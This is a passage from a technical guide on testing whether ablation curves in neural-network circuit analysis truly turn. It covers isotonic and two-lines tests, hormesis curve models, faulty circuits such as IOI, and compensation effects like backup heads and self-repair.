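Whether 6.2 is large depends on how large T would be by chance if the true curve never rose, which in turn depends on which non-rising curve we assume. The most cautious choice is a curve that is flat throughout, because flat stretches produce the most accidental rises. With independent errors, this gives a p-value of 0.23. Assuming the fitted curve instead, which is flat only from 40% to 80%, gives a p-value of about 0.02. A flat curve is an unreasonable assumption for a series that falls by 3.2 in total, but using the fitted curve makes the test somewhat approximate, because the same data determined where that curve is flat.

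With pairing, the choice hardly matters. If the differences among the 40%, 60% and 80% steps all have a standard error of 0.08, T is about 44 and both p-values are far below 0.001.

In practice, a computer can work out the p-value from the prompts themselves:

1. Fit the closest declining curve and calculate T.
2. At each step, shift all the prompts' scores by the same amount so that their mean lies on the fitted curve.
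3. Draw a new set of prompts from the old one, with replacement, keeping each prompt's scores at all steps together. If the prompts come from templates, draw whole templates.
4. Recalculate T, including the fit, and repeat several thousand times. The p-value is the share of repeats in which T is at least as large as the original.

*Testing monotonicity via local least concave majorants* (2014) also uses simulation to set the threshold for testing whether a curve never rises, but it assumes independent errors. Keeping each prompt's scores together avoids that assumption.

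Some smoothing helps when a series has hundreds of steps. *Testing convex hypotheses on the mean of a Gaussian vector* derives tests that compare the averages of neighbouring groups of observations, or fit straight lines to short stretches. *Central limit theorems for the L_p-error of smooth isotonic estimators* (2018) measures the distance between a smooth monotonic curve and a smooth unrestricted one. Both approaches suit gradual recoveries better than a jump caused by a single head, which smoothing may blur.

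A standard isotonic test that is easy to confuse with this one compares a flat line with a monotonic curve, so a significant result means that there is a trend. It can't detect a turn because it assumes that the curve is monotonic.

### Why a significant quadratic term is not enough

Many researchers in the social sciences test for a U-shape by fitting a quadratic,

y = α + βx + γx²

and checking whether γ differs significantly from zero. That only shows that a curved line fits better than a straight one. As the Endocrine Society (2021) pointed out in comments on EFSA's draft opinion, a curve can be non-linear without being non-monotonic. An S-shaped curve is an example.

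The following invented scores decline at every step. The second row is the quadratic that fits them best.

| Heads removed | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Quadratic fit | 3.28 | 1.87 | 0.88 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.36 |

The fitted curve reaches its lowest point at 78% and then rises, although the scores never rise. If each score has a standard error of 0.15, γ is more than eight standard errors from zero.

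Lind and Mehlum, in *With or Without U?*, proposed a stricter test, which requires the fitted curve to slope significantly downwards at one end of the data and upwards at the other. These scores pass that test too, with a fitted slope at 100% that is 3.5 standard errors above zero. Simonsohn (2017), in *Two-lines*, objected that such tests are valid only if the true relationship is quadratic. He found that under realistic conditions the quadratic test can detect a U-shape 100% of the time when the true curve has none, as with a logarithm. It can also miss a real U-shape however large the sample.

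*Bending Over Backwards* (Simonsohn, 2025) explains where the false turn comes from. A published study had fitted a quadratic to data from 188 workers and their supervisors and concluded that moderate use of AI makes people most creative. About 38% of the workers were at the low end of the seven-point scale of AI use, and fewer than 10% were at the high end. Creativity rose steeply among the light users. A quadratic can't level off, so one that fits a steep rise followed by a plateau has to come down again. When Simonsohn left out the light users, the decline among the heavy users disappeared, although their data were unchanged. Ablation curves often have the steep start that causes this problem, because researchers usually remove the most important components first.

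### The two-lines test

Simonsohn instead fits one straight line to the low values of x and another to the high values. The test supports a U-shape only if the two slopes have opposite signs and both are significant. The true curve doesn't have to consist of straight lines, because each slope is an average over its range. The lines must not be forced to meet, since that would let the data on one side influence the slope on the other.

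The difficult part is deciding where to divide the data. Simonsohn's "Robin Hood" procedure moves the breakpoint to strengthen the weaker line, which weakens the stronger one. In simulations, this detected more real U-shapes than the alternatives, including the obvious choice of the quadratic's turning point. Adding a third line for a flat middle section greatly reduced the test's power.

The test finds no U-shape when applied to the whole worked series. With the break at 40%, the upper line is fitted to 1.2, 1.7, 1.6 and 0.3 and slopes downwards, because the final collapse outweighs the recovery. If the series stops at 80%, the upper line rises by 0.1 for every ten percentage points. The z for that slope is only 1.9 with independent errors but about 5 with pairing. Assigning the 40% step to the lower line instead leaves 1.7 and 1.6 above the break, and the slope is negative again. The test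 is designed for one change of direction and plenty of data, so it suits a curve with a hundred steps better than one with seven. The analyst also has to fix the range in advance.

In an early criticism of the test, Yair Heller found an example in which it gave false positives about 20% of the time because the data were noisier in one part of the range than in another. Simonsohn solved this by using standard errors that don't assume equal noise. Ablation studies need the same precaution because the spread of scores across prompts can easily change as more of a network is removed. A simple method is to fit both lines to each prompt separately and then test the average slopes across prompts. This allows for unequal noise and preserves the pairing of scores from the same prompt. The breakpoint should come from a separate set of prompts.

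### Models with a low-dose rise

Toxicologists who expect hormesis often fit a curve with a hump built into it. The usual starting point is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that declines from the untreated level d to a floor c. The Brain–Cousens model adds a term that grows with the dose x:

y = c + (d − c + f·x) / (1 + (x/e)ᵇ)

The Cedergreen model uses a term that levels off:

y = c + (d − c + f·exp(−1/xᵃ)) / (1 + (x/e)ᵇ)

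In both the Brain–Cousens and Cedergreen models, f controls the hump, b controls how steep the later decline is, and e controls where that decline occurs. In the Cedergreen model, a controls how quickly the hump rises. When f is zero, both formulas reduce to the ordinary sigmoid. Analysts usually accept hormesis if the 95% confidence interval for f is above zero, though the size of f is not the height of the hump. In the Brain–Cousens model, b must be greater than 1, because otherwise the decline produced by the denominator can't overtake the steady growth of f·x.

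The Brain–Cousens and Cedergreen models suit an ablation curve that rises at first and then falls, as when a researcher removes suppressors first. They can estimate how much removal gives the best performance and how much eliminates the benefit, but the estimates depend heavily on the model. *Modeling Effective Dosages in Hormetic Dose-Response Studies* (Belz and Piepho, 2012) fitted both models to 23 data sets on plants exposed to toxic substances. Six data sets suited Brain–Cousens better, eight suited Cedergreen better, eight suited both and one suited neither.

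When both models fitted well, their estimates of the important doses differed by up to 26%. When Brain–Cousens fitted worse, its estimate of the best dose was off by as much as 1,768%. The usual measures of fit did little to reveal these errors, since even the poor fits had a pseudo-R² (a rough measure of the variation a model explains) of 0.87 or more. Belz and Piepho recommend always plotting the fitted curve over the data.

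A flexible curve can also overfit by following the noise. The Cedergreen model has six parameters and the Brain–Cousens model has five, so with seven steps there are only one or two more measurements than parameters. Belz and Piepho could estimate every parameter freely in only 6 of the 17 data sets in which the Cedergreen model detected hormesis. For the other 11, they had to fix the parameter *a* by hand. They cite a recommendation of at least four or five doses within the hump, but many studies have only one or two.

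A curve can also be hard to fit if the data stop before the decline is complete. Abbaraju, Robinson and Weiser (2023), in *Modeling Biphasic, Non-Sigmoidal Dose-Response Relationships*, fitted the Brain–Cousens and Cedergreen models to five sets of biochemical measurements. One set showed no significant hump under either model. In another, the response had not reached its floor even at the highest dose. The Cedergreen model gave no reasonable fit to that set, and the Brain–Cousens model fitted it but gave unreliable estimates for the declining part.

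Subtracting a baseline can make a hump larger in percentage terms. In the same paper, subtracting the background signal before fitting left the height of the hump unchanged in absolute terms but raised it by 24 to 42 percentage points relative to the control. Normalised faithfulness involves a similar subtraction, of the fully ablated network's score. If an intact network scores 3.5, a partly ablated version 4.2 and the fully ablated network 1.4, the improvement is 20% of the intact network's raw score but 33% after normalisation.

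The floor c is the response to an infinite dose, but ablation stops at 100% removal, so the final score may not equal c. When f is zero, a disappears from the Cedergreen formula, so the standard test for comparing the Cedergreen model with a plain sigmoid is invalid. Simulating data from the best-fitting sigmoid and fitting both models to each simulated dataset gives a more trustworthy p-value. Neither model suits the worked series, because most of its decline comes before the rise.

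### Adapting the checkpoints to ablation

The six checkpoints need some changes before they will work for ablation curves, and two new ones are necessary.

| Checkpoint | Version for ablation | The worked series |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Flat line | Does the score change at all, in a comparison paired by prompt? | Passes: it falls by 3.2 |
| 2. Monotonic curve | Do the data differ significantly from the closest declining curve? | Passes, but only with pairing |
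| 3. Single outlier | Does the turn survive without any one step, and do new steps on either side support it? | Undecided until the 30% and 50% steps |
| 4. Small effect | Is the rise at least 5% of the range from intact to fully ablated? | Passes: 0.5 / 3.2 is 16% |
| 5. Steepness | For graded weakening, is the change smooth? For whole components, does the same component have a similar effect at nearby points in the order? | Undecided |
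| 6. Number of directions | Is there a turn that the endpoints don't force? | Passes: the rise from 1.2 |
| 7. Agreement across prompts | Do most prompts, and most templates, move the same way? | Undecided without the individual scores |
| 8. Search | Does the turn reappear on prompts that played no part in finding it? | Undecided |

The sixth checkpoint changes because a curve that drops below its endpoint has to rise again, as with the IOI circuit. In the worked series, the lowest score before total removal is 1.2 and the endpoint is 0.3, so the curve didn't have to recover. Once the score reaches 1.6, it has to fall to 0.3 whatever the order, so the final fall isn't evidence about this particular order. The original checkpoint would count that fall and reject the series for having three directions.

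#### Averages that hide opposite effects

A mean curve can turn even if the curve for every single prompt is monotonic:

| | Intact | Some removed | More removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Prompt B | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Mean | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |

Neither prompt has a mechanism that fails and then repairs itself, since prompt A never recovers and prompt B never gets worse, though the mean alone could suggest one. Adding more prompts of the same two kinds would make the recovery in the mean more statistically significant, but that explanation would still be wrong.

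Opposite effects can also make a real change look negligible. In *Influence Score and Transformers interpretability* (2026), removing six heads from a classifier reduced its correct positive answers by 257 and increased its correct negative answers by 50. The combined score, F1, fell by only 0.014. Plotting the two counts separately would show correct positives falling and correct negatives rising.

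The researcher should report the share of prompts whose scores rise at the supposed turn and plot separate curves for groups chosen in advance, such as prompts with the same template or the same kind of right answer. Plotting only the prompts that recovered is circular, because random variation alone would produce a recovery in that group.

#### Searching many circuits and measures

Suppose a researcher tries every combination of five circuits, three orders of removal, two stand-in values and four outcome measures, which gives 120 curves. If none of them really turns and each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, about six will appear to turn. Correcting for the neighbouring steps within one curve doesn't account for the number of curves tested. *Explanation Multiplicity*, a 2026 paper on the same problem, argues in its subtitle that circuit-level evidence "does not survive defensible analytic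 variation".

A turn that appears under only one reasonable set of choices is an example of what *Explanation Multiplicity* describes, and the researcher should report it along with the choices that made it disappear.

Searching through components raises the same problem. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) removed each of the 144 heads in an image model in turn and found that some removals improved image retrieval by up to 1.2%. If no removal had any real effect and the errors were independent, the best one would still have looked about 2.6 standard errors better than the intact model. Removing all the apparently harmful heads together improved results on several test subsets. This is stronger evidence if those subsets were not used to choose the heads. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) calls on statisticians to develop methods for testing many hypotheses at once when researchers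 screen thousands of neurons.

One method that works for ablation curves uses resampled sets of prompts. For each set, the researcher shifts every curve onto its own closest declining fit and records the largest T across all 120 curves. A turn counts as significant only if its T exceeds 95% of these maxima. This is less strict than dividing the significance threshold by 120, because curves from the same network and prompts tend to rise and fall together.

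Comparing a curve with random orders of removal tests whether its turn is unusual for a random order, not whether it is real, since a turn that occurs in most random orders may still be real. *Learning Perceptual Rules in a Fragmented Visual World* (2026) removed an image model's heads in order of importance and compared the results with 20 random orders, plotted as a band one standard deviation either side of their mean. Roughly a third of random orders would fall outside such a band at any given step, so a curve that leaves it proves little. A better test takes the largest rise in each random order and counts how many are at least as large as the rise in the main series. With 20 random orders, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so a few hundred would be preferable.

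Testing the turn on fresh prompts also guards against false positives from a long search, provided the test is strict enough. *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* looks for heads whose removal improves performance on one set of problems and counts them as beneficial only if performance also improves on another. But it accepts any gain above zero, and a set of heads with no real effect would pass that test about half the time. The fresh test should have its own significance threshold and a minimum effect size.

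The fresh set also needs enough prompts. The size of a turn that stood out from many candidates is probably due partly to luck, so the rise on new prompts is likely to be smaller. For the researcher in the worked example to have an 80% chance of confirming a rise of 0.25, half the original, the fresh set needs about 280 independent prompts, assuming the differences between prompts still have a standard deviation of 1.5.

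## Checking whether the circuit is wrong

If a turn in the curve has passed the checkpoints and reappeared on fresh prompts, the next possibility to check is that the circuit is wrong. It may omit components that the task uses or include idle ones. It may also contain the right components but rank them badly, so that the ablation series removes them in a misleading order.

### How each mistake affects the curve

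Two invented networks show what these mistakes look like. The first computes

y = 2a + c − w(1 − g)

Components a and c support the right answer. Component w pushes towards the wrong one, but only when the guard g is missing. The second network computes

y = 2a + c − s

where s is a suppressor that always subtracts 1. In each row of the table, the researcher ablates everything outside the circuit and then removes the circuit's own components in the order given.

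| Network | Circuit, in order of removal | Score of the intact network | Score of the circuit alone, then after each removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | w, c, a (omits g) | 3 | 2, 3, 2, 0 |
| First | w, g, c, a (complete) | 3 | 3, 3, 3, 2, 0 |
| First | g, w, c, a (complete) | 3 | 3, 2, 3, 2, 0 |
| Second | s, c, a (complete) | 2 | 2, 3, 2, 0 |
| Second | a (omits s and c) | 2 | 2, 0 |

Leaving the guard out of the circuit produces a rise in the curve, and adding it removes the rise. But the complete circuit also produces a rise if the guard is ablated before w, so a rise can come from either a missing component or a bad ablation order.

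The complete circuit in the second network has the same curve as the faulty circuit in the first, so you can't tell from the shape of a curve whether the circuit is wrong. Comparing the circuit with the intact network helps here, because the faulty circuit scores 2 and the network scores 3. But that comparison fails in the last row, where a circuit with only one of the three components matches the network perfectly and has a curve that never rises.

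An idle component can't cause a turn, because removing it changes nothing. It only adds a flat stretch to the curve and moves any later turn further along the axis. Components that cancel each other, like the first two terms in the ReLU example, can be removed together without effect, but removing only one changes the output, so they can cause a turn.

### Tests of six published circuits

Shi and colleagues tested six circuits. Two came from transformers compiled from programs, and researchers had already found the other four in trained models. Of those four, the IOI circuit and the greater-than circuit, which completes ranges of years, are from GPT-2 small. The other two are from toy models. The induction circuit continues a sequence that occurred earlier in the text, and the Docstring circuit names the next variable in Python documentation.

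Each circuit faced three strict tests:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should outscore each other about equally often. A circuit fails if its share of wins is significantly outside the range from 40% to 60%.
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the scores of the remaining network should have no relation to the intact model's scores on the same prompts.
- Minimality: every edge should matter more than a useless one. To learn how much a useless edge matters, Shi and colleagues added random paths to the circuit and measured the effect of removing one of the new edges. They did this 10,000 times each for IOI and greater-than. A circuit edge should have a larger effect than at least 90% of these.

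| Circuit | Prompts on which it outscored the model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Always tied | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | 3% | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | 10% | Fail | Fail | Unclear |
| IOI | 24% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | 7% | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The Docstring result is unclear because the paper's main text describes the circuit as minimal, but according to the appendix, fewer than half of the circuit's edges matter significantly more than useless ones.

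The equivalence test counts wins and ignores their size, so a circuit that does very slightly worse on every prompt fails, while one with large errors in both directions can pass. Passing the independence test means only that the test detected no relation, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often it would miss one.

Comparing the circuits with random ones is a fairer test of whether they capture anything. The IOI and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. If a circuit is the mechanism, a random circuit should do as well only when it contains all of that mechanism, and the results roughly followed that pattern. So these circuits capture something real, although they fail every strict test.

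Finally, Shi and colleagues removed the circuits' own edges, starting with those that mattered least. They could remove about half of the greater-than circuit's edges and about a fifth of the IOI circuit's without affecting faithfulness. The IOI circuit's faithfulness did not change monotonically as they removed more edges. They attribute this to the complexity of the mechanism and mention the negative name movers as an example.

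### Why removing everything hurt less

For IOI and greater-than, removing the entire model did less damage than removing only the circuit. This happened when the removed values were replaced with counterfactual ones (from a prompt with different names or years), but not when they were replaced with zeros.

Shi and colleagues suggest that every edge in the circuit may be essential. Breaking any of them would then do about as much harm as breaking all of them, and a large random removal would nearly always break some. But they also found that half the edges in one circuit and a fifth in the other are dispensable. The explanation also implies that removing the circuit should do as much damage as removing everything, but removing everything did less.

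The experiment on whole heads by Vaidyanathan and colleagues supports a different explanation. Once the circuit is removed, the other 118 heads push towards the wrong name, so removing them too brings the score back up. When heads are removed by setting their outputs to zero, the damage from the zeros themselves probably grows with each removal and hides this recovery, but nobody seems to have tested that.

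The IOI circuit does omit something useful, since the other 118 heads help while it is in place. The recovery is not evidence of that omission, however, because removing even a complete circuit could leave behind heads that push the output toward the wrong name.

### When importance scores misplace heads

Most ablation series rank heads by their noising scores, the loss from ablating each head in the intact network. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that these scores misrank several heads in the IOI circuit. Name mover 9.9 ranks first of the 144 heads by denoising but only twelfth by noising. Four backup name movers, which copy names much as the name movers do, rank between 4 and 12 by denoising but between 15 and 128 by noising. A series that removes the most helpful heads first would leave the lowest of these four until almost the end, among heads that seem harmful.

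Denoising scores have the opposite fault. All nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads rank in the top 26 by noising, but only one does by denoising, where their ranks range from 19th to 139th. Their signals are useless unless later heads are working, so restoring one of them to a corrupted run has almost no effect.

Agreement between noising and denoising doesn't guarantee that the circuit is right either. Swapping the two names in the corrupted prompt, instead of using unrelated names, raises the rank correlation between the two methods from 0.509 to 0.919. But noising then leaves all four induction heads out of the top 26, including one that it ranked second with unrelated names.

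Rankings also become outdated as heads are removed. Removing backup head 11.2 raises the logit difference by 0.36 in the intact model but lowers it by 0.24 once the three name movers are gone. Rescoring the remaining heads after every few removals would help, provided the scores come from prompts that aren't used for the final curve.

Ties in the importance ranking are easy to overlook. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, compared two models trained on short logical proofs. The models seemed to share many important heads when a fixed rule chose among heads with equal scores, but the overlap fell sharply when the choice was random. In an ablation series, a fixed rule such as "lowest layer first" could create a pattern in the curve that has nothing to do with importance. Shuffling tied components and repeating the series would reveal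 this.

The other thing to check is the sign of the scores. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) found that the best proportion of positively scored edges in a circuit varied with the model and the task. A researcher who keeps too few negative edges will leave out suppressors. The same study used an optimiser to find circuits with much higher total edge scores than a greedy search found, but these circuits were not much more faithful.

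### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

Keeping the more faithful of two circuits can mean keeping the one that behaves worse on other prompts. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of circuits of equal size. They scored faithfulness on one set of 100 prompts and, on another set, measured how often each circuit gave the same answer as the intact model. (For the greater-than task, they counted correct answers instead.) Among circuits from four automatic search methods on four language-model tasks, the more faithful circuit did worse on the second set in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method.

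These figures make the problem look more serious than it is. Choosing the wrong circuit lost only about one to two percentage points on average. With 100 test prompts and three sets of stand-in values for each, that is roughly three to six answers out of 300, so some of the reversals may be sampling noise. In addition, the behavioural test ran the circuits with stand-in values from other prompts, so it doesn't measure how they work in the intact model.

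The results with zeros are harder to dismiss. Geng and colleagues made small and large edits to the published greater-than circuit, then used faithfulness to choose between pairs of edited versions. The choice was wrong in 4.4% of pairs when the stand-in values came from other prompts and in 53.4% when they were zeros, which is slightly worse than chance. Each wrong choice lost an average of 25.5 points.

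They attribute the reversals to the change in a circuit's surroundings when everything else is ablated. To test this, they restored the intact model's signals on some of the connections outside the circuits in 100 persistent reversals. In 96 cases, faithfulness then ranked the better circuit higher, including on new prompts. Because the search tried up to 50 sets of connections per case, this shows that the surroundings can reverse a ranking, but not how often they are the main cause. The technique is still useful for investigating a turn in the curve. If restoring a few outside signals removes the turn, the components that send them are good candidates to add to the circuit.

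Faithfulness on a single prompt is even less reliable. In one case from Wu and colleagues, the distance between a circuit's faithfulness and the ideal value of 1 was 0.267 with 31 edges, but rose to about 80 as they added more. Values this extreme usually occur when the intact model barely prefers either answer, so plotting the difference without dividing by that preference shows whether the circuit itself got worse.

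### Circuits that change with the data

A circuit may also be wrong because it reflects the particular prompts used to find it. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* repeated circuit searches on resampled sets of prompts and found an average overlap of 0.561, where 1 means identical circuits. Two circuits of equal size with that overlap share about 72% of their edges. More than a quarter of what an ablation series removes could therefore depend on which prompts were sampled.

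Changing the wording can have a larger effect. On subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, Wu and colleagues found two groups of sentence templates whose circuits shared almost no edges. A search over both groups may combine the two mechanisms into one circuit, as *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found when it mixed tasks that a model handles differently. Removing the parts of such a circuit in a single order could produce a turn in the ablation curve that neither mechanism would produce alone. That paper proposes grouping similar examples first and searching for a circuit in each group.

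Circuits with different edges don't always do different things, though. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 sequence-copying circuits from five models, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits looked specialised, but edges specific to one kind of word also worked for the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99% of their performance. The same tests detected a difference in small models the team had trained to use two separate rules, so the negative result is fairly convincing.

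*Explanation Multiplicity* comes closer to the opposite conclusion. Its circuits were more stable than random ones of the same size (instability scores of 0.27 and 0.42, respectively), but their behavior was almost uncorrelated. The two studies are compatible because Bayat Makou and colleagues changed only the words, while *Explanation Multiplicity* also varied the search objective, the ablation method and the outcome measure. *Explanation Multiplicity* covered only one model and one task.

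There may be no single right circuit. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) defines *strong non-uniqueness* as the existence of two equally faithful circuits with little overlap. If only one of them produces a turn, the turn depends on the choice of circuit, and the researcher should report both curves. *Certified Circuits* (2026) offers guarantees that a circuit will stay the same under limited changes to the data used to find it. This would make a series easier to reproduce, but a stable circuit can still be wrong.

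### Five checks

| Check | Expected result if the circuit is wrong | Expected result if the circuit is right |
|---|---|---|
| Change the replacement value | The turn remains | The turn remains, unless the replacement caused it |
| Reorder the removals | The same component raises the score in most orders | The same, if that component is a suppressor; the turn disappears if a bad ranking caused it |
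| Compare random circuits of equal size | Many do as well as the proposed circuit, if it is badly wrong | Almost none do as well |
| Add the suspected missing components | The turn shrinks or disappears, and the circuit matches the model better | The turn remains |
| Find the circuit again and use held-out prompts | The components change, and the turn comes and goes with them | Mostly the same components return, and so does the turn |

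The first two checks are best done before the others, because they can show that the replacement or the ranking is causing the non-monotonic curve. They can't distinguish a wrong circuit from a right one that contains a suppressor.

Like the random removals recommended earlier, random circuits should have the same mix of component types as the proposed one. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reports that in one Llama model, MLP blocks make up about 4% of the components but as much as 41% of a circuit. An unmatched random set would consist almost entirely of attention heads, and removing it would probably do much less damage for that reason alone.

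A circuit can do well against random sets and still be missing components. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) studied how Gemma-2 9B learns from examples to add one to every sum, so that 3+3 becomes 7. Ablating six heads reduced its accuracy on this task from 86% to 0% and made it do ordinary addition perfectly, while ablating six random heads had very little effect. But the search had ignored heads below a fixed threshold, and three of those also contributed meaningfully to adding one. Ye, Jia and Ren accept that their circuit is not fully faithful or complete.

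Using both noising and denoising helps find missing components. If either of two heads can do a job alone, removing one has no effect, so noising can miss both, while denoising finds each of them. Denoising can miss heads when the job needs both, but noising finds them. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) compared circuits found by each method and by a combination of the two. The combined circuits were only about as faithful as those from noising alone, so checking only faithfulness may not reveal that interchangeable components are missing.

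As a control, the researcher should repeat the test with the same number of random components of the same types, because a larger circuit may have a smoother curve whichever components are added. The researcher should also choose the candidates on one set of prompts and measure the new curve on another. Otherwise it is easy to keep adding components until the turn disappears by chance.

### What the result says about the circuit

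When a correction removes the turn, that counts against the original circuit only if the correction also brings the circuit closer to the intact model. Leaving out the suppressors can smooth the curve without making the circuit more accurate. In the second invented network, for example, dropping s changes the curve from 2, 3, 2, 0 to 3, 2, 0. This removes the turn, but the circuit now scores 3 while the intact network scores 2, so it matches the network less well than before.

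If the curve still turns after a reasonable correction, that is not evidence against the circuit. Ahmad and colleagues found that apparent compensation in four language models was mostly opposition already present in the intact model. If the same is true of the model being studied, an accurate circuit has to include the opposing components, and its curve may turn because of them. The monotonicity proof by Hadad and colleagues doesn't cover ordinary ablation, so it gives no reason to expect a correct circuit's curve to decline steadily. A turn that remains doesn't prove the circuit right either, because the correction may have added the wrong components.

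A smooth decline is weak evidence in a circuit's favour. The one-component circuit in the second invented network is perfectly faithful, and it also passes the completeness test, because c and s cancel when a is removed. Only ablating c and s separately in the intact network would show that they affect the task. Among real circuits, Shi and colleagues reported a non-monotonic curve for IOI but not for greater-than, yet the greater-than circuit had more than twice the proportion of unnecessary edges that the IOI circuit had.

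## Checking whether other components compensate

If the curve still turns after every reasonable correction to the circuit, the remaining components may be compensating for the damage. As the three-component model showed, compensation flattens a curve more easily than it turns one. If later components restore 70% of each loss, removing each head that contributes 1 point still lowers the score by 0.3 points. The score can rise only if compensation grows by more than the step takes away, or if the step removes something harmful.

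### Accounting for each step

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, divide the damage from an ablation into parts that add up exactly:

H = D − R − B − N

H is the fall in the logit difference. D is what the removed components added to the logit difference directly, without going through any later component. The other terms measure the model's response to the removal. R is the reduction in how much suppressors lower the logit difference, and B is the net change in what all the other components contribute. N comes from the model's final normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before the model computes logits. The curve rises between two steps if R + B + N increases by more than D does.

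In this invented series, nothing responds until the third head goes.

| Heads removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution removed (D) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Compensation so far (R + B + N) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Score | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |

Compensation never makes up more than half of the loss, but the curve still rises at the third step because compensation grows by 1.5 there and the loss by only 1. An overall figure such as "70% restored" therefore can't show whether the curve turns, since that depends on how compensation builds up from step to step.

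### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues found the first clear case of compensation, the backup name movers in the IOI circuit. Gong and colleagues later measured their response: removing the three name movers raised the direct contribution of the eight backup heads from 0.57 to 1.68. The response grew as they removed more of the name movers, while matched random heads showed no such trend. When they repeated the full ablation with the backup heads held at their values from the intact network, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57 (the match with the earlier figure is a coincidence). The backups' response therefore reduces the damage to the logit difference. But the backup heads were already contributing before the ablation, so it is too strong to call the group as a whole "dormant".

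McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found compensation in a much larger model, Google DeepMind's Chinchilla 7B. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport an athlete plays, and replaced one layer's output at a time with its output on other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the total damage was smaller than the layer's direct contribution, even though ablation can also disrupt later layers and so add to the damage. In their examples, a later attention layer contributed more after an earlier one was ablated.

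Late MLP layers responded too. In the intact model they often lowered the score of the most likely answer, which McGrath and colleagues call erasure, and after an ablation they lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two responses together made up for about 70% of the loss. At layer 23 of 32, where the response was most predictable, nearly all of it came from reduced erasure. The name "Hydra effect" is a little misleading at that depth, because hardly any of the response is new support for the answer. At every layer past the 13th, the average response was smaller than the loss, so these results explain a flat curve but not a rise.

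### Single heads on ordinary text

Both of those studies used narrow sets of prompts. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed individual heads from several model families on up to a million tokens of ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct contribution. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

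Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied widely between tokens. On some tokens, the compensation more than made up for the removed head's contribution, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction. Compensation can therefore make the curve for a single prompt rise even when the average curve falls.

Part of the response came from normalisation. If S is the scale of the residual stream before the ablation and S′ the scale afterwards, and no later component changes, then

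change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct contribution

Removing a head usually shrinks the residual stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains gets larger. Suppose the right token's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.2 and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.204, a rise of about 0.1, even though the head was helpful and no other component has compensated. With the same head contribution, a logit difference of 3.5 would fall by 0.13, because the rescaling adds less to a smaller value. This is another reason to prefer the logit difference to a single logit.

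Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation restores around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average. They treat this figure as rough because they had to cap each token's share between 0 and 100% to avoid extreme values. Other studies found a smaller role. When Gong and colleagues held normalisation fixed, the backup heads in the IOI circuit kept about 80% of the growth in their effects. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the responses they checked to normalisation. They swapped activations between paired prompts, which need not shrink the residual stream as zeroing activations does, so the 30% and 4.5% estimates may both be right for the methods that produced them.

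A second part came from what Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure neurons. If a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the net loss is only 0.3x. A few neurons often accounted for much of this effect. In Llama-7B, the most responsive of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP layer compensated for at least 10% of one head's contribution in over 40% of the cases examined. That share is partly due to selection, because the most responsive neuron was chosen separately for each token. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of tokens. A list of compensating neurons from one set of prompts may therefore be of little use on another.

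### Compensation that raises the score

Gupta and colleagues provide the best evidence that compensation can exceed the loss on average. They studied IOI in Pythia, a family of models trained on the same data in the same order. In each model, they zeroed the heads that contributed most to retrieving the right name until they had removed about 0.8 points of direct contribution, then tested the ablated model on 2,000 new prompts. They repeated the ablation with the most responsive backup heads frozen at their values from the intact model, and again with the main suppressors frozen too.

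| Model | D | R | B | N | Loss H | H, backups frozen | H, both frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.797 | 0.583 | 0.161 | 0.120 | −0.067 | 0.078 | 0.728 |
| 1B | 0.795 | −0.045 | 1.021 | 0.045 | −0.226 | −0.125 | 0.815 |
| 1.4B | 0.756 | 0.003 | 0.752 | 0.028 | −0.027 | 0.354 | 0.464 |
| 12B | 0.851 | 0.076 | 0.144 | 0.049 | 0.581 | 0.878 | 1.018 |

The negative losses mean that the three smaller models did slightly better without heads that had helped them. Freezing both groups turned each gain into a clear loss, which is strong evidence that the responses caused the gains.

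The gains are less certain in two of the models. Subtracting the normalisation term, which zero ablation probably inflates, leaves a loss of 0.05 in the 410M model and no change in the 1.4B model. Only the 1B model keeps a substantial gain, of 0.18. These figures are calculated from the published averages, and repeating the experiment with normalisation held fixed would settle whether the gains remain.

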